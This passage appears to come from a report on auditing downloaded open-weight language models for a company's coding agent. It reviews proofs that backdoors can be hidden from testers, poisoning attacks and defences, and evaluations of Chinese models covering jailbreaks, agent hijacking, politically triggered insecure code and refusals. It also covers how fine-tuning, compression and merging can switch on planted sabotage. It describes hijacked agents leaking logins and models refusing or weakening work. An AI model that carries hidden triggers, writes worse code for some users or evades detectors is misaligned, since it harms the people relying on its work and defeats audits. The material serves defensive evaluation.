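The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. In the backdoored version, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers but contain a faint regularity along a secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can use it to flip the classifier's answer with a small change to the input.

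Detecting the regularity without knowing the direction is a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient method for solving it would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which cryptographers base codes meant to resist quantum computers. Any practical detector for this backdoor would therefore be a major breakthrough in code-breaking.

The developer can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof of training would miss this unless it also showed that the random numbers had not been tampered with, for example because the verifier had supplied them. A customer also can't certify that the finished classifier is robust to small input changes, because no efficient test distinguishes a robust classifier from one whose answer on any input can be flipped by a small change.

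Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random weights and the ReLU, a common activation function. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a weak pattern confined to a few coordinates of high-dimensional data.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the first construction with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean models. But modern networks have many layers, and developers usually train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in a network's random starting weights could survive that training.

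*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers, including some built on transformers. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 against these backdoors. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has random noise added to its weights, so the noise itself might still look suspicious.

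### Language models under obfuscation

One white-box theorem does cover language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the honest developer also obfuscates the model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand its code. The theorem requires a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. With it, no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs.

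A backdoored program gives different outputs from a clean one on some inputs, so the proof uses an intermediate program. Suppose the backdoor activates when the prompt contains a secret password of λ bits. The backdoored program stores a scrambled version of the password that is 2λ bits long, and checks whether the prompt contains a password whose scrambled version matches it.

If the scrambling is good, no efficient test can detect whether the stored number has been replaced with a truly random one. There are only 2^λ passwords but 2^(2λ) possible stored numbers, so a random number almost certainly matches no password. The check then never succeeds, and the program with the random number behaves exactly like the clean one. Obfuscation makes these two programs indistinguishable, so the original backdoored program is also indistinguishable from the clean one.

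For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide the password in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that one exists and suggest a pattern of typos as an example. They note that a second language model could correct the typos before the prompt reached the suspect model, though an attacker might then find another way to hide the password.

The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary open-weight model, because developers don't obfuscate their models in this way. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Choudhary and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation remains impractical. The company would also have a good reason to reject an obfuscated model, since obfuscation would remove most of the benefit of having the weights.

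### A backdoor that survives unlimited computing power

All these proofs would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying mathematical problems. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box result whose undetectability doesn't depend on any such problem being hard. It covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

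- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. For some constants α and β, any two points x and y satisfy α‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖, where g is the rest of the network.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

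For these networks, whose first layer compresses n numbers into m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compressed a million numbers into 100, this bound would be 0.01, so even a tester with unlimited computing power would flag backdoored models at most about one percentage point more often than clean ones.

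The proof relies on the fact that an honest network's random compressing matrix maps an enormous number of inputs to almost zero. Finding one of these near-cancelling inputs is infeasible, but a developer who generates the matrix and the input together knows one from the start. Generating them together makes matrices with more near-cancelling inputs more likely, but Bogdanov and colleagues proved that the number varies very little from one matrix to another, so the bias is small. Even a tester who found a near-cancelling input would learn little, because honest networks have them too.

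The bound can't be much lower, because a simple test has an advantage of roughly √(m/n). The test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, and the total is slightly smaller, on average, for backdoored models. That advantage is not negligible by cryptographic standards, so the result is weaker in this respect than the earlier ones. In the researchers' demonstration, which compressed images of 784 pixels into 256 numbers, √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the bound guarantees very little. They left a precise estimate for future work.

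This backdoor also gives its owner a different kind of power. Adding the secret input z to any input x changes the input noticeably but leaves the output almost the same:

‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ ≈ 0

The owner could use this to make an image-matching system treat two different pictures as the same, or to prove who trained the model. It does not let the owner choose the network's output, so the owner could not use it to make a coding agent leak a password. Whether stronger kinds of control are possible is an open question.

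Assuming that lattice problems are hard, nobody without the secret can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those its holder can produce. The 2022 construction for random Fourier features had no such guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without that construction's key can efficiently find stronger attacks than the key provides.

### Backdoors installed through poisoned data

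The attackers in these theorems control the weights, the random numbers or the whole training process. An outsider who poisons training data controls much less. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that this difference is important.

Kaneko considers the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. In the poisoning attacks the theorem covers, the model can learn this rule only from labelled examples, which pair triggers with the bad response and other inputs with a normal one. If training on m such examples installs the backdoor, then training is a method for learning the rule from m examples. A defender with the weights and m labelled examples from the same source can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the backdoored one.

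An attacker therefore can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. A secret key doesn't help, because it can affect the model only through the same labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, giving attacker and defender equal numbers of examples. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

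The theorem applies to a defender who already has labelled triggers and therefore knows that the model has a backdoor, so it doesn't show that anyone will notice a poisoned model. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a separate problem from detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. The result would help most after an incident, when a company had collected some triggers and wanted to block similar ones.

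In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to find the examples instead of starting with them. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender usually needed somewhat more examples than before, and with ten strings it mostly failed even with 10,000 examples. But Kaneko gave the search the bad response to look for, which the company wouldn't know.

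If the poison entered during the model's original training, repeating the attacker's procedure could also be expensive, since it might mean training a large model again. The theorem does not cover attackers who design poisoned inputs around a secret key instead of drawing them from the same source as the later triggers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) introduce methods that provably remove backdoors without detecting them, even backdoors that are undetectable. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

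Their simplest method applies when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. If three points lie on a straight line, the value of a linear function at one of them can be calculated from its values at the other two. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line with x*, runs the model on them and calculates the answer for x* from the outputs. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

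An attacker may have corrupted the model's answers for x* and everything near it. But each point the defender queries is, taken by itself, a typical random input, and the model must be right on most of those to pass an ordinary accuracy test. The method needs no new data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the input dimension, n. However, errors grow roughly in proportion to n, so the model must be very accurate to begin with.

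Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for two other classes. One consists of tasks where the answer is close to a polynomial in the inputs, though the errors grow much faster as the polynomial's degree rises. The other consists of "Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs, which combine a limited number of strong patterns. Shallow decision trees are an example. For these functions, the defender uses the suspect model only to identify the patterns, then measures their strength on fresh data and builds a complete clean model.

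These methods all work without access to the weights, even if the developer is dishonest. But they require the task to have a simple mathematical form and its inputs to follow a known distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

Nobody has shown that writing code or summarising text has such a form. For example, the company can't work out the correct summary of one contract from the summaries of two random contracts. A related but more practical method is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. The 2022 paper proved that this protects a classifier against triggers smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

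### What the theorems mean for a downloaded language model

Most of the theorems don't cover the company's candidate, an ordinary transformer whose layers are all trained, including the one that turns tokens into numbers.

| Result | Tester | Models covered | Does it cover the company's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (2022) | Black-box, limited computing | Any classifier | Not strictly, but the same idea should work for text |
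| Random features (2022) | White-box, limited computing | Networks with one random hidden layer | No |
| Obfuscation (2024) | White-box, limited computing | Obfuscated networks and language models | No, because the model is not obfuscated |
| Sparse PCA (May 2026) | White-box, limited computing | Image classifiers with noise added to their weights | No |
| Random compression (July 2026) | White-box, unlimited computing | Networks that meet the three constraints | No |

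The signature result matters most for red teaming. A prompt can easily hold a signature, and a coding agent reads text that strangers wrote, so an attacker could put the signature in a code comment. If the company's model had such a backdoor, no feasible number of test prompts would reveal it.

Kaneko's survey of earlier work includes a 2024 paper by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. They claim that even someone with full access to the weights can't trigger the backdoor. This doesn't prove that the modified weights look normal, so an auditor might find an odd mechanism but have no way to learn what it does.

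Nobody has proved that an ordinary language model can contain a backdoor that someone with the weights cannot detect. A proof would need a mathematical description of the weights that honest training produces, and nobody has such a description for a large transformer. The existing proofs avoid this difficulty by using random layers, obfuscation or added noise.

Nobody has proved the opposite either, and a guarantee covering every possible network seems out of reach. Kaneko cites a 2025 result by Christiano and colleagues on defenders that try to recognise triggers as they arrive. If strong obfuscation exists, no efficient defender can do this reliably when the attacker may choose any program of reasonable size. A guarantee limited to models produced by ordinary training might still be possible.

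The company therefore has no proof that scanning its model's weights is futile, or that a good enough scanner would find every backdoor. It is somewhat better protected against an outsider who can only poison training data, because Kaneko's theorem rules out the strongest kind of cryptographic protection for many such attacks. The theorem does not limit a malicious developer, who can write to the weights directly.

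The undetectability theorems concern only whether a tester can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. When a trigger arrives, a backdoored coding agent still has to run a command or send a file to do damage, and the theorems don't show that this action can be hidden from whoever controls the machine.

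## What tests of Chinese open-weight models have established

Since the theorems don't settle the matter for ordinary language models, the company has to rely on measurements. The best-documented outside tests of downloadable weights are of models from Chinese developers. Government institutes have measured what these models can do and how easily people can misuse them. Two American firms have checked whether the models write worse code when a prompt involves politics.

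### The government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

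The differences in security were larger. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection against an agent. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

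These results support claims about how often particular models failed particular tests. Tests of one developer's models can't establish Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's claim, in the same announcement, that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI described the results as preliminary and acknowledged limitations in its methods.

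CAISI's later evaluations covered different ground:

| Model and publication date | What CAISI measured | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives | Misbehaviour that depends on a hidden trigger |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Ability, censorship in four languages | Hijacking and jailbreaks |
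| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Ability and cost | Hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Ability, hijacking, misuse for hacking and biology | Censorship |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with AISI) | Hacking ability and willingness to attempt it | Other abilities, hijacking, biology and censorship |

None of these evaluations searched for backdoors or hidden objectives, or checked whether a model's code changed with the user's identity.

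The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why outside tests of ability are useful. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) estimated a gap of about eight months, using benchmarks it had selected in advance, two of which were not public. On one private test, which required rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

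CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on its own servers. It checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model. When an automated red team tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed ones. DeepSeek's poor result on hijacking therefore does not apply to every Chinese developer.

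Jailbreak results vary between developers too. The Next Web reports that a three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack from a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. In these tests, the American models ran with their developers' external filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a downloader's machine. The comparison therefore shows what users of each model would get, but it can't show which model's weights are safer without filters.

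CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web page code in Chrome. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

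In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It never effectively refused. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights, but anyone downloading them would still need evidence that they are the weights the institutes tested.

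Small differences in such scores mean little. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the Chrome benchmark, while UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24% in a report the same month. The broader ranking is more reliable, because AISI separately reached a similar one. Import AI (2026) reports that on AISI's 70 narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had matched it with. AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

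### Censorship depends on the language

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2% to 3%.

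The gap between languages was wider for Kimi K2 Thinking, although the figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's because CAISI had added questions since that evaluation. CAISI found that the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found the same pattern in other models. Six of eight models that answered sensitive questions factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. If the company's summariser will handle Chinese documents, an audit in English could miss most of its political bias.

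### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike tested the full DeepSeek-R1 model to see whether political bias could spread to work unrelated to politics (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers ran the raw weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the model's instructions. One version was left plain, and the other 120 each added an irrelevant phrase, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each version, for 30,250 answers per model. A language model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

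The share of R1's programs that were vulnerable rose from 19% with no added phrase to 27.2% with the Tibet phrase. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the exact figure is 43%. R1 also refused to write code for the spiritual movement Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning.

Chance could produce a gap as large as the one for Tibet. Each version had 250 answers. If the baseline did too, and all the answers are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Among 120 added phrases with no real effect, three or four would show a gap at least this large in either direction. CrowdStrike reports significant increases for several phrases that mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, and chance is a less likely explanation when the increases cluster around related topics. But CrowdStrike doesn't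 mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

*gersonkroiz's Shortform* describes a failed attempt to replicate the result, in which gersonkroiz and a colleague tried four approaches in a research programme under Neel Nanda. One copied CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers, 20 tasks and five answers per task. Another used 282 samples from an existing security test and graded them with a program that checks code against fixed rules. Neither showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

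The failed replication is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison with 100 answers per group would detect the difference less than a third of the time. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither replicator had a security background. In their grading, 85% of R1's programs counted as vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate.

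CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming results. It could settle much of the doubt by publishing its prompts, answers and grades.

### Booz Allen's trials

In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and one American model. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), describes more than 2,800 trials in which the models wrote, checked or modified code for different kinds of user. The firm also asked the models for tools that the Chinese government would oppose, such as an FBI platform for Chinese whistleblowers.

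| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals of tasks China would oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score overall, although the figure for Qwen3-Coder attracted the most attention. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi's score was lower than Claude's. A buyer who excluded Chinese models would have rejected the one that wrote the most secure code in the test.

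The percentages may rest on few programs. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but because of refusals, only 1,016 received a vulnerability score. Five models, 27 triggers and eight tasks make 1,080 combinations, so there was less than one scored program per combination on average. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times but gives no confidence intervals.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. If a model refuses some tasks only for government users, the programs it writes for them cover a different mix of tasks from the programs it writes for other users.

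The study's best feature is a set of paired requests that differ only in whether they concern China or Russia. A model that objects to military work should refuse both, while one that protects China should refuse only the request about China. Booz Allen states that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but that can't be right if DeepSeek refused only 8% of such tasks.

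It is also unclear whether Booz Allen ran the Chinese models locally or used them online. Its report lists both online services and locally hosted models, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online (*Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*). An online service can add its own instructions or filters, so a result from one may not apply to downloaded weights.

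In the same article, two outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence didn't support the causal claims, and that real officials would be unlikely to name their employer in a prompt. The AI researcher Heim found the study credible but thought the difference in security was probably small in practice. He added that a coding agent could learn a user's identity without being told, for example from a licence notice at the top of a file.

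Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the US government. In its report, it recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and describes its results as a snapshot from a single experiment.

### From worse code to intent

Even if Qwen3-Coder does write worse code for a US agency, deliberate planting is only one possible explanation.

| Explanation | How it would produce worse code | A test that would separate it |
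|---|---|---|
| Chance | Some phrases look bad by luck when researchers try many | Choose one phrase in advance and repeat the test on new tasks |
| Grading | Political words in the code affect the grader | Remove the words before grading, or try to exploit the code |
| Prompt effects | Any unusual context changes the code | Swap Tibet for a region that is not sensitive in China |
| Training data | The model learned from hostile or low-quality text on the topic | Look for the effect in the raw text predictor, before fine-tuning |
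| Censorship training | Training the model to avoid a topic harms its other work on it | Compare versions from before and after that training |
| Deliberate planting | The developer trained the model on insecure code for certain users | Examine the training data and the developer's records |

Small samples have already misled researchers in this area. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* screened 46 models from 28 developers for different treatment of topics sensitive in China. This treatment seemed widespread in a test with eight prompts, even among developers outside China, but a test with 32 sensitive prompts and 32 matched ones found it concentrated in Chinese models.

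The effects of prompt wording on generated code are also well documented. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that small grammatical changes to a request affect the security of code from open models. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) warns that irrelevant text about security may change a model's code. Booz Allen compared prompts that gave a US agency as the employer with prompts that gave no employer, so its headline figure can't show whether Qwen3-Coder reacts to the United States or to governments in general. Its list of triggers includes a Chinese government agency, which would have made a better comparison.

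*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) has a stronger design, though it studies refusals instead of code. Its prompts are identical except for the cities and the government they name, and it compares Chinese models with American ones. The same approach would work for code. Let v be the share of programs with a vulnerability:

D = (v with trigger − v with control), suspect model − (v with trigger − v with control), reference model

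If any model would react to the trigger in the same way, D is close to zero. A large D shows that the suspect model reacts unusually strongly, but not why.

CrowdStrike favours censorship training as the explanation. It suggests that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and that R1 came to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative things and then behaved badly when prompts contained them. When training in one area causes bad behaviour in others, researchers call it emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike saw similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model based on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's answers, so the bias may have passed through those answers.

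Booz Allen's results fit this explanation only loosely. MiniMax refused the most political tasks, but its code security changed much less than Qwen3-Coder's, and Kimi refused about a third of the political tasks with no change in code security. Four models are too few to rule the explanation out. Researchers could test it directly by giving a clean model the same political training, with no code in it, and checking whether the model's code became less secure.

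Neither firm claims that a developer planted the flaws. CrowdStrike says it "seems unlikely" that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional and saw no backdoors. Heim called deliberate sleeper agents with these triggers "pretty implausible". Some press coverage went further. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* uses the verb "injects", which implies an act by the model, and describes the model as designed to suppress sensitive inputs.

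The details of CrowdStrike's result also fit poorly with sabotage. A saboteur would presumably want a reliable effect and code that looks sound. When the prompt included the Tibet phrase, almost three quarters of R1's programs were still not vulnerable, and one of CrowdStrike's examples of bad code was not valid PHP. But a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks like an accident. If sabotage and careless training were equally likely to produce this pattern, it would not change the odds of sabotage.

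The case for intent is much stronger for political refusals. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives developers a known reason to train models to refuse. R1 refused even when CrowdStrike ran the raw weights. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that Chinese models refused even a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as requests became more extreme. The Chinese models therefore seem to follow a rule about the topic itself.

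The company can decide about its coding agent without settling intent. If 19% of a model's programs are vulnerable with no trigger, someone has to review its code anyway. To find out whether context raises that rate, the company could run the same tasks with its own name, industry and licence notices, and again with neutral ones.

### Comparable tests of American models

Testers have used American models mostly as a comparison group. CrowdStrike ran its prompts on two open-weight models from Western companies, and reports that Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong. In Booz Allen's trials, Claude wrote more secure code when the user was from the US government.

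These tests used triggers chosen mainly for their sensitivity in China, so they can't show whether American models have triggers of their own. An equivalent test for American models would use subjects on which American developers train their models to be cautious. The closest example in these tests is the Islamic State, which both firms included among their triggers, but neither gives a separate result for it.

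Other work shows that the security of American models' code also depends on context. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested two GPT-5 models, a Gemini model and DeepSeek-V3.2 with prompts that put convenience in conflict with security. With ordinary prompts, DeepSeek did worst of the four models, writing secure code in 37 of 75 cases. The differences between the models disappeared under the strongest pressure to favor convenience.

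Models from outside China can be politically biased too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's findings alongside bias in Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody has shown that Grok's bias affects the code it writes, but CrowdStrike's explanation, if correct, would apply to any model whose developer trained it to favour a political line.

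## Whether audit findings still hold after the model is changed and deployed

The company's findings so far describe one set of weights, run with a tester's settings. The company plans to fine-tune the coding agent on its own code and will add instructions and tools. It may also compress the weights to fit its hardware or run the model on an outside host. Each of these changes can alter the behaviour that the audit measured. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card that limits its findings to one specific release and calls for new evaluation after merging, distillation or retraining.

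### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on harmless coding tasks, then gave them harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
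| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4%, 66.1% | 15.2%, 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3%, 72.4% | 13.7%, 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3%, 86.0% | 6.0%, 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1%, 42.0% | 40.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2%, 77.8% | 19.9%, 3.2% |

Some of the rise in completed harmful tasks may reflect greater skill, since GLM's success on harmless tasks also rose, from 23% to 73%. The fall in refusals is better evidence of a loss of safety. It also leaves the company's agent with one less defence against prompt injection.

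Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals by changing the first few words of an answer. Most of Llama's refusals began with "I can't", and fine-tuning made it much more likely to start on the task instead. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to begin with "I can't", its completion rate fell from 63.4% to 48.1% on harmful coding tasks, but also from 84.3% to 46.8% on harmless ones. An automated search found openings that increased refusals while reducing performance on harmless coding tasks by only about 1.8%.

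How much safety a model loses when it is trained further depends heavily on the training. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The original model gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time, one medical version 61.2%, and the other 4.8%.

The damage from fine-tuning can also be limited to certain behaviors. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of an AI using tools. In staged scenarios, the model then leaked information in about 24% of runs, up from 4.6%, and filtering the training data made little difference. But the fine-tuned models scored 0% on tests for scheming, so an auditor who repeated only those tests would have missed the change.

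Separate safety filters have the same weakness. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning of filter models raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%.

These effects are hard to measure precisely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could noticeably alter a safety score. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently, and that automated graders are unreliable on such answers. So the company should read some of the answers as well as the scores.

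### Compression

Quantisation to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of sixteen values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models and their compressed copies the same prompts. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the compressed copy complied, c the number on which only the original did, and n the total. The change in the compliance rate is

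shift = (b − c) / n

The original and compressed versions of Llama-3.2-3B responded differently to 67 of 400 jailbreak prompts. Only the original complied with 54 of these, and only the compressed version complied with the other 13, so compression lowered compliance by about 10 percentage points. If compression had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

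Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, an automated grader found harmful content in 18.0% of the original's answers and 24.2% of the compressed copy's. Human grading showed a larger increase, of 19 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 33). The third model showed no significant change.

Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which are much closer to the originals. Their grades differed from the originals' on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the differences roughly cancelled out, so a few changed answers are not evidence that compression has made a model less safe. Random errors as large as the 4-bit rounding errors also had almost no effect on average. The effect of compression therefore depends on the particular rounding, and the company can't predict it from the number of bits.

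Quality scores can't replace a safety test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while quality stayed roughly level or improved. Seven of the ten used the 4-bit formats AWQ or GPTQ. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models, and Kaya found no shift with it. That makes Q4_K_M a sensible first choice, but neither study tested a model larger than about 7 billion weights.

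### Merging and delayed sabotage

A malicious developer can plant behaviour that appears only after the customer changes the model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, trained models to behave well as released but badly after simulated fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a compromised Llama-3.2-3B complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 4.4% for the ordinary version. After fine-tuning on harmless code, the compromised model complied with 89.9% and the ordinary one with 42.7%. Because the ordinary model also complied with many more harmful requests after fine-tuning, the customer couldn't treat such a rise as evidence of sabotage.

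In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to compression, pruning (removing some of the weights) and merging (combining the weights of related models to combine their skills). They compromised four models in three ways each, then applied 13 kinds of change to each of the 12 compromised models. Before any change, the planted behaviour appeared in at most about 6% of tests. Afterwards, it appeared in at least 20% of tests in 137 of the 156 cases.

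Merging models was among the most effective triggers. When the researchers merged a compromised Llama model with a clean one, compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to between 93% and 98%, depending on the merging method. A customer who checked both models separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

These attacks complicate the earlier advice to download a signed original and quantise it in-house, because quantising it could activate something the developer had planted. Testing the compressed copy would reveal a model that had begun complying with harmful requests or advertising a product. It might not reveal another of Zhan and colleagues' attacks, in which compression activated a backdoor that still needed a trigger phrase. After one common kind of compression, the Llama model answered in Chinese 95% of the time when the prompt contained a three-word trigger, and in English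 otherwise.

### System prompts, tools and memory

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model reads before each task. According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses requests overall, and have less effect on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose a stricter prompt raises refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 95%, but also raises refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 20%. A standard measure of discrimination is

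d′ = z(harmful requests refused) − z(harmless requests refused)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In this invented example d′ is about 2.5 with either prompt, so the model has become more cautious but no more discerning. A test that contained only harmful requests would make the new prompt look like a clear improvement.

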